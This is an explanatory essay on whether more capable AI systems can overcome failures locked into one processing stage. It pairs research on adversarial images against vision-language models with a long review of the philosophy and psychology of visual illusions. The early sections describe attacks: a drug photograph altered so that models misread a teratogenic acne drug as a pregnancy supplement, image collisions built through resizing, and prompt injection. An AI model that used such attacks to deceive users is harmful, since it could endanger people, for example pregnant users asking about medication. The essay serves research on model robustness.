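# Can greater capability remove encapsulated vulnerabilities in AI systems?

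## What is an encapsulated vulnerability?

An encapsulated vulnerability is a failure that arises in one stage of a system's processing and that the system's own reasoning cannot correct during use. The idea comes from the study of human perception, but image recognisers and language models have failures that look similar. This raises the practical question of whether greater capability removes such failures or whether somebody has to repair the faulty stage itself.

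The standard human example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal when one ends in arrowheads that point inwards and the other in arrowheads that point outwards. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) describes, the lines still look unequal to a person who has measured them and knows they are equal.

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) describe an AI example in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*. They altered the pixels of a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, so that image-recognition software would register it as Natalben, a supplement for pregnant women. A person looking at the altered photograph still sees Roaccutane. When asked whether one can take this while pregnant, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking answered that it is generally safe, which would have been a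 sensible answer about Natalben. Five other models gave the same verdict in each of five repeated queries, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug.

The altered photograph is an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has changed, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) recounts a well-known early demonstration in which a small calculated change to a picture of a panda made a model label it a gibbon with high confidence. OpenAI compared such inputs to optical illusions. Researchers usually cap the change with a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the most that any pixel's value may change as a fraction of its full range. The Roaccutane photograph needed ε = 32/255, about an eighth of the range, whereas 8/255 is typical for natural images. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the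 printing on the box, which models read well.

In prompt injection, someone instead places text in material that a model will read, such as a web page, and the model obeys it as an instruction. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this from their own attack, saying that an injection subverts the model's instructions while their photographs change only what the model takes the picture to show. The distinction may be less clear than this suggests. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) points out that a language model with a shared vocabulary initially gives a word the same numerical code whether it appears in an instruction or in data. That alone is weak evidence against the distinction, because the model also receives the surrounding words, which could show whether the word belongs to an instruction or to data.

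In philosophy of mind, a process is informationally encapsulated when it draws only on its inputs and its own stored information, not on information held elsewhere in the system. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this the central mark of a mental module. Cognitive impenetrability is the weaker property of being encapsulated from beliefs, goals and other central knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a process can be cognitively impenetrable without being informationally encapsulated. For example, speech perception might ignore everything the listener believes but still draw on the sight of the speaker's lips.

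### Four meanings of "more capable"

"Greater capability" is at least as ambiguous as "encapsulated". It can mean scale, as in a larger model trained on more data. It can mean more inference-time compute, which is the computation a model uses to produce one answer, mostly for written reasoning. It can mean skill, as measured by results on the task itself. It can also mean the ability to study a system, find the faulty part and redesign it. The system itself may have that ability, or only its developers may.

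One of these kinds of capability can improve without the others. A developer can enlarge the language part of a model and leave its image processing unchanged. A model can score very well on ordinary photographs without ever having been given one that somebody altered on purpose. An engineer can remove a fault by retraining the faulty part, which the model may not be able to do itself. So "a more capable model would not make this mistake" can mean four different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

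### The encoder and the reasoner

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Its vision encoder turns patches of the image into lists of numbers, a projection converts these into the form the language part uses for words, and the language part then processes the image and question together. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused* that in most current models the image comes before the question, and each position in the input can draw only on earlier ones, so the model computes the image's numbers without access to the question.

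This is one of the most literal cases of encapsulation in engineering. Neither the question nor any later reasoning can change the image code. But the language part stores its learned knowledge in the same weights that process the image's numbers, so that knowledge can still affect how the model interprets the image.

The argument that capability cannot help is easiest to see in symbols. Write f for the encoder, x for an input, z = f(x) for its code, and g for the reasoner, which answers from z. Let x′ be the altered photograph of Roaccutane and y a photograph of Natalben. If the attack achieves f(x′) = f(y), then

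g(f(x′)) = g(f(y)) for every g.

That line does not depend on how good g is. A better g could more cautiously answer "check the label" to both photographs, but this would be less useful to people who do have a box of Natalben. It can reach a better compromise between the two cases, but it still cannot distinguish them.

The data-processing inequality generalises the point. In words: processing a signal cannot add information about whatever the signal is a signal of. Let A be the correct answer, X the image and Z = f(X) its code. The mutual information I(A; X) = H(A) − H(A|X) measures how far the image reduces uncertainty about the answer, where H(A) is the uncertainty beforehand and H(A|X) what remains after seeing the image. If the encoder works only from X and the reasoner only from Z, then

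I(A; g(Z)) ≤ I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X).

The inequality assumes that the reasoner gets information about the image only through Z. A caption, a second photograph or a look at the original file would each break that assumption. The inequality also sets an upper limit on what the reasoner can do, but that limit isn't necessarily low. A reasoner may fall far short of what Z would allow, which leaves room for a better one to improve on it.

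### Lost, unused or overridden

A model can therefore give a wrong answer for three reasons. The evidence may be lost before reasoning begins, it may survive in the code but go unused, or the model may use it and then override it with something else.

*Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the strict form of loss in working systems. Many models shrink an image before encoding it, which completely erases some differences between images. The team built pairs of images that have opposite correct answers but reach the model as identical bits. In one pair, one picture has three marks and the other has two. All 45 attempts succeeded across three models, while none of the 147 control attempts did. The paper proves that every reasoner scores exactly 50% on such a pair, even with instructions to look again or any number of further reasoning passes.

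The same work also covers partial loss. The best accuracy a reasoner can reach on a pair of images is ½(1 + TV), where TV is the total-variation distance between the distributions of their codes. TV ranges from 0, when the distributions are the same, to 1, when the codes never overlap. A distance of 0.2 caps accuracy at 60%. If the encoder has no randomness, accuracy is capped at 50% when the two codes are identical, but some reasoner could separate the images perfectly if the codes differ at all.

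That last result suggests that, in the Roaccutane case, the altered photograph's code probably still contains information that would reveal the alteration. Zhang and colleagues' method moves this code towards the target's but does not need the two to be equal. Exact collisions also seem rare outside the laboratory, since Cakiroglu and colleagues could build them only for certain resize settings, and natural images are seldom a suitable size. The collisions prove that total loss can happen in deployed image processing, but they do not show how much ordinary error it accounts for.

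Even if the evidence survives, a particular reasoner may be unable to use it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. In standard information theory, it carries as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text, since unlimited computation would decrypt it, yet a reader who cannot break the cipher learns nothing. They therefore define information relative to a family V of permitted predictors, as the amount by which seeing X improves the best prediction of A available within V. By this measure, computation can create information. If X is the encrypted message, t is decryption, and V contains only predictors that can read plain text but cannot break the cipher, then I_V(t(X) → A) > I_V(X → A) ≈ 0. A better reasoner amounts to a larger V, so it may extract an answer from the same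 code that a weaker one could not use.

When models answer wrongly, they often seem to have encoded the right evidence without using it. Veikherman and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect whether the model's representation of an object supported its true colour, material or shape. On errors made by two open models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they estimate that the right evidence was present 84.4% and 70.0% of the time, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. Steering the model's attention towards the object corrected errors with detectable evidence at twice the rate of other errors. Both models are small and were answering simple questions about unattacked images, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for adversarial examples.

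*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes something similar in six models. On 83 samples where altering the image hardly changed the output of one of the models, a probe on each model's encoder could tell altered images from clean ones with 72–79% accuracy, while the answers almost never changed. Chance accuracy is 50%, so the encoders held a moderate signal. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) gives direct evidence that the language part can make up for weak vision. Takishita, Gala and colleagues interfered with the processing that lets image patches share information, and found that the language part could largely recover the lost performance.

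Overriding should instead produce errors that lean towards what the model expects, and disabling whatever carries the expectation should restore the answer shown in the picture. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) describe a mechanism of this kind in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*. They showed models a blue strawberry and asked what colour strawberries usually are. When a model correctly answered "red", between 2.5% and 4.8% of its attention heads (components that move information between positions) supplied the stored knowledge late in processing. Removing those heads flipped 68–96% of the correct answers to the colour in the picture. The override was correct here because the question asked for stored knowledge, but the same mechanism could cause an error when the question is about the picture.

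Such mistakes occur, and examples in the prompt can reduce them. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), two models given 16 worked examples attended less to the parts of the encoded image that favoured the expected answer and more to the parts that supported the true one. Even without examples, hiding the misleading parts raised accuracy on all five tasks, which suggests that those parts had been causing errors.

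For a better g, then, the three cases predict different things, and the prediction also depends on which kind of capability has grown.

| | Evidence lost | Evidence unused | Evidence overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, more data | Helps only if the image processing changes too | Can help | Could go either way, since expectations may grow stronger as well |
| More reasoning per answer | Cannot help | Can help if the reasoning draws on the neglected part of the code | Can help if it checks the expectation against the image |
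| Higher skill on ordinary inputs | Guarantees nothing about the colliding inputs | Weak evidence of improvement | Weak evidence, since expectations are usually right |
| Ability to redesign the system | Can help, by changing the encoder or its input | Can help | Can help |

Only lost evidence is, by definition, beyond the reach of reasoning. Unused evidence creates an encapsulated vulnerability if nothing the model does while answering can make it use that evidence, and an override creates one if reasoning cannot suspend it. These cases look alike from outside because the model gives a confident wrong answer in each. A successful probe is evidence that the information survived, but a failed probe doesn't show that it was lost, since the probe itself may be bad.

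### Correcting the stage and working around it

Correction in use, which philosophers call synchronic penetration, means that knowledge or reasoning immediately changes a stage's output. Correction by retraining, which they call diachronic penetration, means that practice or training changes the stage itself over time. A stage can allow one kind of correction but not the other.

In *Position*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on pictures that are easy to check by eye but hard to put into words, such as text hidden in a scene, distorted characters and colour-blindness plates. Scores were close to zero, including for both the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and adding three worked examples to the prompt barely helped. Retraining only the smaller model's vision encoder raised first-try accuracy on the three tasks to between 87% and 94%, while retraining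 only its language part left accuracy below 1%.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the encoding destroys the evidence before reasoning begins. The experiment supports the slightly weaker claim that this language part could not learn to use whatever the encoder gave it. On the colour-blindness plates, retraining the language part raised the share of cases where the model found the right answer within 32 tries from 1.3% to 14%, which might reflect traces of evidence left in the encoding or just better guessing. The gains did not carry over to held-out tasks in other visual styles. The tests used models from mid-2025 or earlier.

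A right answer also doesn't prove that the stage has been corrected. Correcting it would move f(x′) back towards f(x), the code of the honest photograph. But a system can also work around the error, leaving f(x′) unchanged and reaching the right answer by another route, as a person does by measuring the Müller-Lyer lines with a ruler. In the notation above, the workaround gives the reasoner a further input W, and I(A; Z, W) can exceed I(A; Z) without any change to Z.

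How much W adds depends on whether it shares the fault. Zhang and colleagues altered a screenshot of a news article so that models wrongly identified its subject as Elon Musk. When the prompt asked what the article said about the person, the model read the headline, looked up the full article and gave the right name. Google's reverse image search, which seems an equally natural check, returned results about Musk when they gave it a photograph of Donald Trump altered to match Musk.

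## Is human perception closed to what people know?

Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) contains the best-known argument that much of human perception is closed to what people know. Fodor divided the mind into input systems, which turn signals from the senses into a description of the world, and central systems, which use that description to decide what to believe and do. He thought that only the input systems were modules. Almost anything a person knows may bear on what they should believe next, so a system cut off from most of that knowledge could not decide sensibly what to believe. A system that only has to identify a dog ahead might need much less of it.

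### Fodor's modules

Fodor gave nine marks of a module, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in roughly these terms:

- Domain specificity: it handles a narrow class of things, such as faces or the grammar of sentences.
- Mandatory operation: it runs whenever its stimulus appears, whether or not the person wants it to.
- Limited central accessibility: the person cannot inspect its intermediate steps.
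- Fast processing: it takes half a second or less.
- Informational encapsulation: it draws only on its inputs and its own store.
- Shallow outputs: it delivers cheap, general descriptions, such as "dog" but not "proton".
- Fixed neural architecture: it has its own circuitry in the brain.
- Characteristic breakdowns: damage can disable it and spare most other abilities.
- Characteristic development: it matures on a similar schedule in everyone.

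A module needs only most of these marks, but encapsulation is close to essential because it helps explain several of the others. An encapsulated system can finish sooner because it has less information to consult, and it runs whether or not the person wants it to because it is insensitive to what they want.

For Fodor, closed perception has two benefits: it is fast, and it does not bend to wishes or expectations. In one experiment he cited, people matched pictures to a description with 96% accuracy when each picture was shown for only 167 milliseconds. On the second benefit, the psychologists Firestone and Scholl, in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), credit their colleague Alan Gilchrist with comparing such perception to a free press. A tired person looking at a hill may want to climb it now, but may later need it as a landmark or a refuge from a flood. If tiredness made the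 hill look higher, it would seem to offer more safety than it does.

These are reasons why encapsulation would be useful, but they don't establish that human vision has it. Fodor's main evidence was that illusions persist. The Müller-Lyer lines, for example, still look unequal to people who know they are equal. If the process that produces their apparent length had access to that knowledge, it would presumably use it, so Fodor inferred that it has no access. The philosopher Müller (2005) points out in *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision* that Fodor, after discussing the illusions, called his arguments so far "impressionistic".

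### Pylyshyn's narrower thesis

The cognitive scientist Pylyshyn (1999), in *Is vision continuous with cognition?*, defended a more exact claim. He accepted that knowledge can affect vision as a whole, but argued that it cannot alter the workings of "early vision", the part that computes specifically visual properties such as motion, depth and the three-dimensional shape of surfaces. On his account, knowledge can affect what people see only before early vision, by directing attention to certain places or properties, and after it, by helping them recognise what they are looking at. To recognise a woman as Ms Jones, for instance, people may draw on anything they know about her habits and whereabouts.

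Pylyshyn also defined what would refute him. A system is cognitively penetrable if the function it computes is sensitive to the person's goals and beliefs "in a semantically coherent way", meaning that its output changes in a way that makes sense given what the person believes. Solving a crossword is penetrable in this sense, since a new fact leads the solver to a more sensible answer. A belief that only turned up the signal from some feature detector would not count.

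On this view, early vision may still use context from elsewhere in the image and assumptions about how light and surfaces usually behave, but it seems to follow its own rules. One of Pylyshyn's examples, from the psychologist Gaetano Kanizsa, shows a partly hidden figure with complete octagons on either side. Anyone reasoning about the picture would guess that the hidden figure is an octagon too, yet people see a lopsided shape continuing behind the cover. This adds to the argument from illusions, because the picture is ambiguous and vision resolves the ambiguity differently from the way the viewer would by reasoning.

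The narrower thesis is easier to defend but settles less. A reply published with the article, *Cognitive impenetrability of early vision does not imply cognitive impenetrability of perception* (1999), objected that early vision is at best one component of perception, and not the one that most knowledge-based theories are about. The thesis is also hard to test. When knowledge changes what people report, a defender can place the effect before or after early vision, so the thesis has content only if there is an independent way to tell where early vision begins and ends. Pylyshyn identified early vision by what it computes and admitted that nobody knew precisely where it was in the brain.

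### The case for penetration

The philosopher Paul Churchland replied to Fodor in 1988. He pointed out that people can switch between two views of an ambiguous figure, such as the Necker cube (a line drawing of a cube that can seem to face either of two ways). He said they do this by changing their assumptions about the object. He also cited the nerve fibres that run from higher brain centres back to the visual cortex, and the fact that people gradually adjust to lenses that invert their view.

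None of this evidence is decisive. Firestone and Scholl cite experiments in which the cube flipped according to which corner people attended to, because attended surfaces tend to look nearer. The returning fibres must carry something, but their existence does not show that they carry beliefs. Stokes and Bergeron (2015), in *Modular architectures and informational encapsulation*, note that Fodor explained the adjustment to the lenses as a change within perception itself. Even if he was wrong, the adjustment is slow, which makes it a form of retraining rather than correction in use.

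The philosopher Andy Clark and the psychologist Gary Lupyan make a more ambitious case against encapsulation, based on a family of theories called predictive processing. On these theories, the brain continually predicts sensory signals from a stored model of the world. When a prediction is wrong, the error passes upwards and revises the model. The brain also estimates each error signal's reliability, called its precision, and gives reliable signals more weight. An illusion is then a reasonable guess that is wrong because the picture breaks a rule that ordinary scenes follow. Since prediction happens at every level of processing, knowledge could in principle affect any level.

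Lupyan and a colleague showed people a picture to one eye while flashing patterns at the other, which usually keeps the picture out of awareness. People were better at detecting a hidden picture of a kangaroo if they had just heard the word "kangaroo". Firestone and Scholl explain this as an effect on memory, in which the word makes faint traces of the picture easier to recognise. Lupyan accepts nearly the same mechanism but concludes that the word affects perception, because it activates a stored visual appearance and he considers visual memory part of seeing. The disagreement is mostly over where perception stops. On either account, information can help a person detect what is in front of them.

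### The colour of hearts and bananas

The philosopher Fiona Macpherson based much of her 2012 case for penetration on an experiment that the psychologists Delk and Fillenbaum published in 1965. They showed people shapes of the same colour, including a heart, a circle and a square, and asked them to adjust the background colour until it matched each shape. People chose a redder background for the heart than for the circle or the square. Since the shapes were all the same colour, something about the heart being a heart seems to have made the difference.

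The simplest explanation is that knowing hearts are red changed people's answers but not how the heart looked to them. This is less plausible than it sounds, because the shape and the background were both in view, so people would have been saying that two colours matched when they looked different. They might do so if the difference was barely visible, or if they had guessed what the experimenters hoped to find.

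Macpherson thinks the heart really did look redder, probably because people imagined a red heart and, in effect, laid it over the one they saw. She counts this effect of mental imagery as cognitive penetration. The philosopher Ned Block accepts the role of imagery but asks why penetration of that kind matters. He argues that mental images are slow and take effort to form, so a theory can exclude them from perception proper and keep a boundary between perceiving and thinking.

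Block has good evidence that images and percepts can combine. In an experiment by James Brockmole and colleagues, people saw 12 dots in a five-by-five grid, then 12 different dots in the same grid, and had to find the one position that neither set had filled. When the gap between the sets was a tenth of a second, they retained only about four dots from the first set. But when the gap was longer than about 1.5 seconds and they imagined the first set on top of the second, they retained more than 90% of the dots they had seen, even after five seconds. If people can do this with 12 dots, it seems possible that they could also tint a heart.

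The colour effect might also arise without any belief. The visual system may have learned from many examples that heart shapes tend to be red, and may keep this association in its own store. The effect would then be compatible with encapsulation, just as a speech module might fill in a missing sound from its own stock of words. One could test this by changing what people believe without changing their visual history, for example by convincing them that a particular heart is the emblem of a club whose colour is blue. If the heart still looked redder, the stored association would probably be the cause.

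Later experiments used pictures of objects with a typical colour. People adjusted a picture of a banana until it looked grey, and they tended to overshoot and leave it slightly blue. Stokes and Bergeron describe how the researchers measured this. The memory colour index is

M = d / s,

where d is how far the "grey" setting lies from the person's true grey, in the direction away from the typical colour, and s is the colourfulness of the setting they choose when asked for the typical colour itself. Witzel and colleagues, who conducted one of these studies, explain the result as a weighted combination. The eye's signal indicates grey, memory indicates yellow, and the percept falls between them, so the person adds blue to cancel the yellow.

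Firestone and Scholl answer with a test that anyone can try, which is to look at a grey banana. The experiments imply that it looks more than 20% yellow, which should be easy to see, yet Firestone and Scholl predict that a reader will see no yellow. This is a strong objection, because a reader can compare a grey banana directly with a matching grey background. It suggests that at least part of the measured shift comes from the adjusting task and not from how bananas look. The heart experiment is harder to dismiss in this way because its participants did make a direct comparison, but there too the visual system's own associations could explain the result.

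### Six pitfalls

Firestone and Scholl counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that claimed to find effects of thought, desire or emotion on perception. They argued that no study had yet shown a true effect, and that six mistakes could account for the findings. For each mistake, they gave cases in which a better-controlled experiment had undermined the original claim.

| Pitfall | Original claim | Result of the follow-up |
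|---|---|---|
| Testing only where the theory predicts an effect | Thinking about unethical acts makes a room look darker | The effect also appeared where a real darkening should have cancelled out |
| Confusing judgement with perception | Throwing a heavy ball makes the target look farther away | The effect disappeared when people reported only how far away the target looked |
| Participants guessing the aim | A heavy backpack makes a hill look steeper | The effect disappeared when people had another explanation for the backpack |
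| Differences in the images themselves | Black faces look darker than White faces of equal average brightness | The difference survived blurring, even for people who thought the blurred faces had the same race |
| Shifts of attention | Changing one's assumptions flips the Necker cube | The flip depended on which corner people attended to |
| Confusing memory with perception | Moral words are easier to see in a brief flash | Words about clothing had the same advantage, probably because related words bring each other to mind |

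The first pitfall rests on what Firestone and Scholl call the El Greco fallacy. The painter El Greco gave his figures strangely long bodies, and some people once thought an eye defect made him see the world stretched. But the defect would have stretched his view of the canvas too, so he would have had to paint a figure in ordinary proportions to make it look like the model.

The room experiment has the same structure. Suppose that guilt darkens everything a person sees by an amount b. A room of brightness v then looks like v − b, and a grey patch of brightness p looks like p − b. When the person picks the patch that matches the room,

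v − b = p − b, so p = v.

The original study used a numerical scale, so a real darkening of what people saw could have changed their answers. Firestone and Scholl replaced the numbers with actual grey patches. A real darkening would make the patches look darker too, so it should not change which patch people choose. People who had thought about unethical acts still chose darker patches, so the effect was not an equal darkening of everything in view.

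The argument depends on b being the same for both things. Hackel and colleagues questioned this assumption in another study, in which people who held a wide rod judged a doorway-like gap to be narrower, even when they answered by adjusting a second gap. They suggested that only the first gap may have looked narrower, because people expected to walk only through that one. Firestone and Scholl had anticipated this objection and had asked people to imagine walking through both gaps. The assumption is less secure in the brightness study, because a room and a grey patch differ much more than two gaps do. The argument does not apply to the heart experiment, where the background was not a heart and there is no reason to expect any reddening to affect both the heart and the background.

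In one of the best of the 34 commentaries printed with the article, Levin, Baker and Banaji made people choose which of the blurred faces was Black and which White. 75–80% chose correctly, so the blurring had not removed the information about race. Their original study also included an experiment with a single ambiguous face, which one group believed to be Black and another believed to be White. Differences between images can't explain that result. Firestone and Scholl reply that the participants knew the study was about race and shading, and that some of them answered by adjusting a copy of the same face, which would bring back the El Greco problem. Neither side has quite settled the matter, because the blurring experiment is weaker than it first appeared and the ambiguous face still needs a test in which people cannot guess the purpose.

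Balcetis and Cole questioned the controls, arguing that an invented cover story creates expectations of its own. They preferred measures on which participants would not know which answer helped the hypothesis. In one of their studies, people had to stand at a set distance from some chocolate or from dog faeces. Anyone to whom the chocolate looked closer would have to stand farther from it, a result few participants would guess. This makes it harder for participants to please the experimenter, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that their judgement changed rather than their perception. As Firestone and Scholl observe, a driver who knows that a mirror distorts distance can act on that knowledge without seeing the distance any differently.

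Firestone and Scholl's critique succeeds against the experiments that researchers have rerun. It also shows that many others need better controls, but not that all of them are mistaken. Firestone and Scholl accept that a single effect that avoided every pitfall would refute them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its 2025 revision, still describes the evidence for penetration as weaker than its supporters suggest.

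### Does attention count?

Much of the remaining disagreement concerns attention. Firestone and Scholl compare its simpler forms to moving one's eyes or switching off the lights. Both actions change what a person sees by changing the input, and their effect is the same whatever the person's reason for doing them. Egeth (1999), in *The cognitive impenetrability of visual perception*, notes that psychologists were already arguing in the 1960s that attention to a place could influence vision while readiness for a certain meaning could not.

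The comparison with turning off the lights works less well for attention to features. Someone looking for a red shirt can attend to red across the whole visual field, and here the content of the thought matches the change in processing. Block describes how, when someone attends to a direction of motion, cells that prefer that direction respond more strongly, cells that prefer other directions respond less, and some cells shift their preference towards it. Beck and Clevenger cite a study in which people searched film clips for either humans or vehicles. The tuning of visual areas shifted towards whichever they were looking for, even in the primary visual cortex, where most visual signals first reach the cortex.

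Quilty-Dunn, in *Attention and Encapsulation* (2017), nevertheless argues that attention never breaches encapsulation. He defines encapsulation by which stored information a process can access. In a well-known picture that seems to contain only scattered black blotches, people often see a Dalmatian once they are told it is there. Their knowledge of dogs may guide attention to the right places and features, and attention then changes how the visual system processes the shape. But the process that computes the shape does not access the belief about the dog, because a separate process accesses that belief and adjusts the first one.

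This definition of encapsulation is coherent, and it explains why Block can accept that attention deeply affects perception and still keep perception separate from thought. It also means that encapsulation alone does not make an error uncorrectable. The person told about the Dalmatian now sees it, so in practice the error has been corrected, even if Quilty-Dunn is right that no information crossed the boundary. A failure is an encapsulated vulnerability only if attention cannot fix it either.

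### What a persisting illusion shows

The weak step in Fodor's argument is the assumption that a belief available to a process would visibly affect its output. A predictive-processing theorist can reply that the belief does reach the visual system, where a strong assumption about how scenes usually work outweighs it.

The difference is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that vision by itself makes one Müller-Lyer line look longer by an amount D, and that a belief says the true difference is zero. Let πᵥ and π_b be the precisions of the visual estimate and the belief, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. The standard rule for combining two independent estimates gives an apparent difference of

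d = D × πᵥ / (πᵥ + π_b).

If the visual process is encapsulated, the belief has no weight, so π_b = 0 and d = D. If the belief has one-nineteenth of the weight of the visual estimate, d = 0.95D. The illusion is then 5% smaller, but the person would still say that it persists. People therefore cannot tell just by looking at the lines whether the process is closed or belief has a small effect on it.

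But the same formula counts against the simple version of the rival explanation. Suppose the visual estimate has a typical error of 2 millimetres and a ruler has an error of half a millimetre. A belief based on the ruler then has 16 times the precision of the visual estimate, so the illusion should shrink to one-seventeenth of its size, which it plainly does not. If the belief reaches the visual process, that process must therefore give it far less weight than its reliability warrants. A process that gave the belief no weight, however reliable the belief was, would be an encapsulated process described in other terms.

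A supporter of predictive processing therefore needs an independent reason for the low weight. Firestone and Scholl complain that these theories "allow everything but demand nothing", because they credit returning signals when knowledge changes perception but are also compatible with cases where it does not. One possible reason comes from Moshe Gur, a critic of penetration, who argues that the returning connections in the visual system are too coarse to alter fine spatial detail. If so, knowledge might still affect coarse properties, such as the overall tint of an object, but not the exact length of a line. The theories would then predict that some parts of vision are more open to knowledge than others.

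The direct way to separate the two explanations is to measure the size of the illusion in people who have just learned that the lines are equal and in people who have not. If belief has some weight, the informed group should see a smaller illusion. The gap should grow when the belief is more certain, and also when the figure is dim, blurred or brief, because the visual estimate is then less reliable. If perception is encapsulated, there should be no gap under any of these conditions. Finding no gap could not prove that the weight is exactly zero, but it could show that the weight is too small to matter.

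Such an experiment would also need to account for informed people correcting their answers without seeing anything differently, or looking at the shafts and ignoring the arrowheads. A search task in which the target line stood out only because the illusion made it look longer would help with the first problem. If knowledge really weakened the illusion, people would then take longer to find the target, which they would be unlikely to do just to please the experimenter. The researchers could control attention by fixing where people looked and giving them a second task. They would also have to test people soon after telling them about the illusion, since long practice with the figure might retrain the visual process itself.

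## Do illusions fade with practice, expertise or intelligence?

Practice makes the Müller-Lyer illusion smaller. Psychologists call this illusion decrement and have known about it since the time of Charles Judd, who published *Practice and its effects on the perception of illusions* in 1902. Whether it is evidence against the view that knowledge can't influence vision depends on what practice changes. People could be learning how long the lines are, learning where to look, or retraining the process that estimates length.

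### Practice

Coren and Girgus (1972), in *Illusion decrement in intersecting line figures*, measured how much illusions weakened with practice. They tested 40 students, each on one of four illusions. Students given the Müller-Lyer figure adjusted one line until it looked as long as the other. They did this once at the start and then every minute for five minutes, studying the figure in between. On average, the illusions lost about 45% of their strength. None disappeared, and the decline seemed to be levelling off.

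The scale that recorded the settings was on the back of the figure, so the students could not have learned the right answer from it. Coren and Girgus mention eye movements as a possible source of correction. If the eye jumps to where a line seems to end and lands in the wrong place, the miss indicates that the estimate of length was wrong. The visual system could use such errors to adjust itself without access to the person's beliefs, so even an encapsulated process could improve with practice, though this would be retraining rather than correction during use.

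It matters whether the illusion would eventually vanish. Suppose that its size after practising for a time t, as a share of its starting size, follows the curve

m(t) = a + (1 − a)e^(−kt),

where k is the speed of improvement and a is the share that no amount of practice removes. Five minutes is too short to tell whether a is zero. Girgus, Coren and colleagues (1975), in *The assessment of components involved in illusion formation*, therefore had people look at one of two versions of the Müller-Lyer figure for ten minutes a day on five successive days. The illusion levelled off in both versions. It stayed larger in the version that gave more opportunity for distortion in the eye and the early visual pathways, which suggests that practice removes one component of the illusion and leaves another mostly intact.

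Girgus and colleagues call the component that fades "cognitive", but it need not consist of beliefs. Porac and Coren, in *Transfer of illusion decrement*, found that practice on one version of the figure also weakens the illusion in other versions, and that this transfer is greater the more alike the versions look. Being aware of the differences between the figures did not affect how much carried over.

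A shift of attention could explain part of the decline. In *Testing day*, Mundy (2014) gave 306 people a short task before showing them the Müller-Lyer figure. Some spent five minutes looking at large shapes made up of small ones and reporting the small ones, while others reported the large ones. The illusion was then weaker than normal in the first group and stronger in the second. Nobody had practised on the illusion itself, so a temporary habit of attending to detail was enough to weaken it. Practice may work the same way, by teaching people to look at the line and ignore the fins at its ends. Parker's (1962) thesis cites an experiment in which the illusion recovered after a rest, as one would expect if part of the improvement were temporary.

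### Childhood and culture

People get far more visual experience in childhood than in five minutes with a figure. In the 1960s Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits had researchers test the illusion in societies around the world. They measured its size by the point of subjective equality, which is how much longer the shorter-looking line must be before people judge the two lines equal. It was 19% for adults in Evanston, Illinois, 1% for San hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari and 0% for Suku children in the Congo.

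Segall and his colleagues suggested that carpentered surroundings were responsible. People who grow up among rooms and boxes learn that certain angles indicate a nearer or farther corner. When they see the same angles at the ends of a line, their visual system treats one line as farther away and therefore longer.

McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion*, used these results to argue against Jerry Fodor's view that the assumptions behind the illusion are innate. They argue that experience shapes the illusion during childhood but largely stops shaping it afterwards. Children's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with those of adults from the same society, so most of the difference between societies was already there by the age of 11. In South Africa, many more men than women had gone to work in cities and mines, yet men and women scored much the same. McCauley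 and Henrich compare this to the way adults who grew up speaking Japanese often cannot hear the difference between the English sounds r and l, which people who grew up with English hear without trying.

This argument concerns where the visual system's assumptions come from. McCauley and Henrich accept that the data do not show that knowledge corrects the illusion on the spot or that experience changes it in adults. If they are right, an adult in Evanston might have avoided the error with a different childhood, but still cannot correct it by reasoning.

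Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, reply that culture does not create the illusion at all. They rely mainly on cases in which it appears without the experience that is supposed to produce it:

- Guppies that had learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food preferred the line that looks longer to people, even though the two were equal. They had grown up in a clear-walled tank with gravel and plants.
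- Nine children in India, aged 8 to 16, had cataracts from birth and had seen almost nothing before surgery. Two days after the operation, all nine saw the illusion in every version. If they had been guessing, the chance of all nine choosing the same way on even one version would have been 1 in 512.
- Blindfolded people who traced a raised version with a finger also had the illusion. One line had to be 30% longer to feel equal, against 28% for the same illusion by sight.
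- In laser scans of natural landscapes, lines with the fins that make them look longer did tend to come from longer objects. Scenes with buildings in them showed the pattern no more strongly.
- The illusion survives when curves or dots replace the fins, so it does not require the sharp angles of carpentry.

Amir and Firestone also found problems in the original survey. Segall's team excluded people whose answers suggested confusion, which in some societies meant more than half of them. People were excluded if they chose the longer-looking line every time, but someone with a very strong illusion would do the same. With everyone included, the Zulu sample came closer to the Western ones. The South African mine workers had one of the weakest illusions, even though they spent their days among straight rails and tunnels. Most of the non-Western groups lived in rectangular houses. One person who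 ran the tests admitted feeling an urge to correct people who gave an unexpected answer.

These problems weaken McCauley and Henrich's argument from children. A bad translation of the instructions would affect both the adults and the children of a society, so it could produce the same correlation without any difference in what people saw. McCauley and Henrich partly anticipated this worry, noting that African farming peoples with quite different languages gave similar results, which would be surprising if translation errors explained much of the variation.

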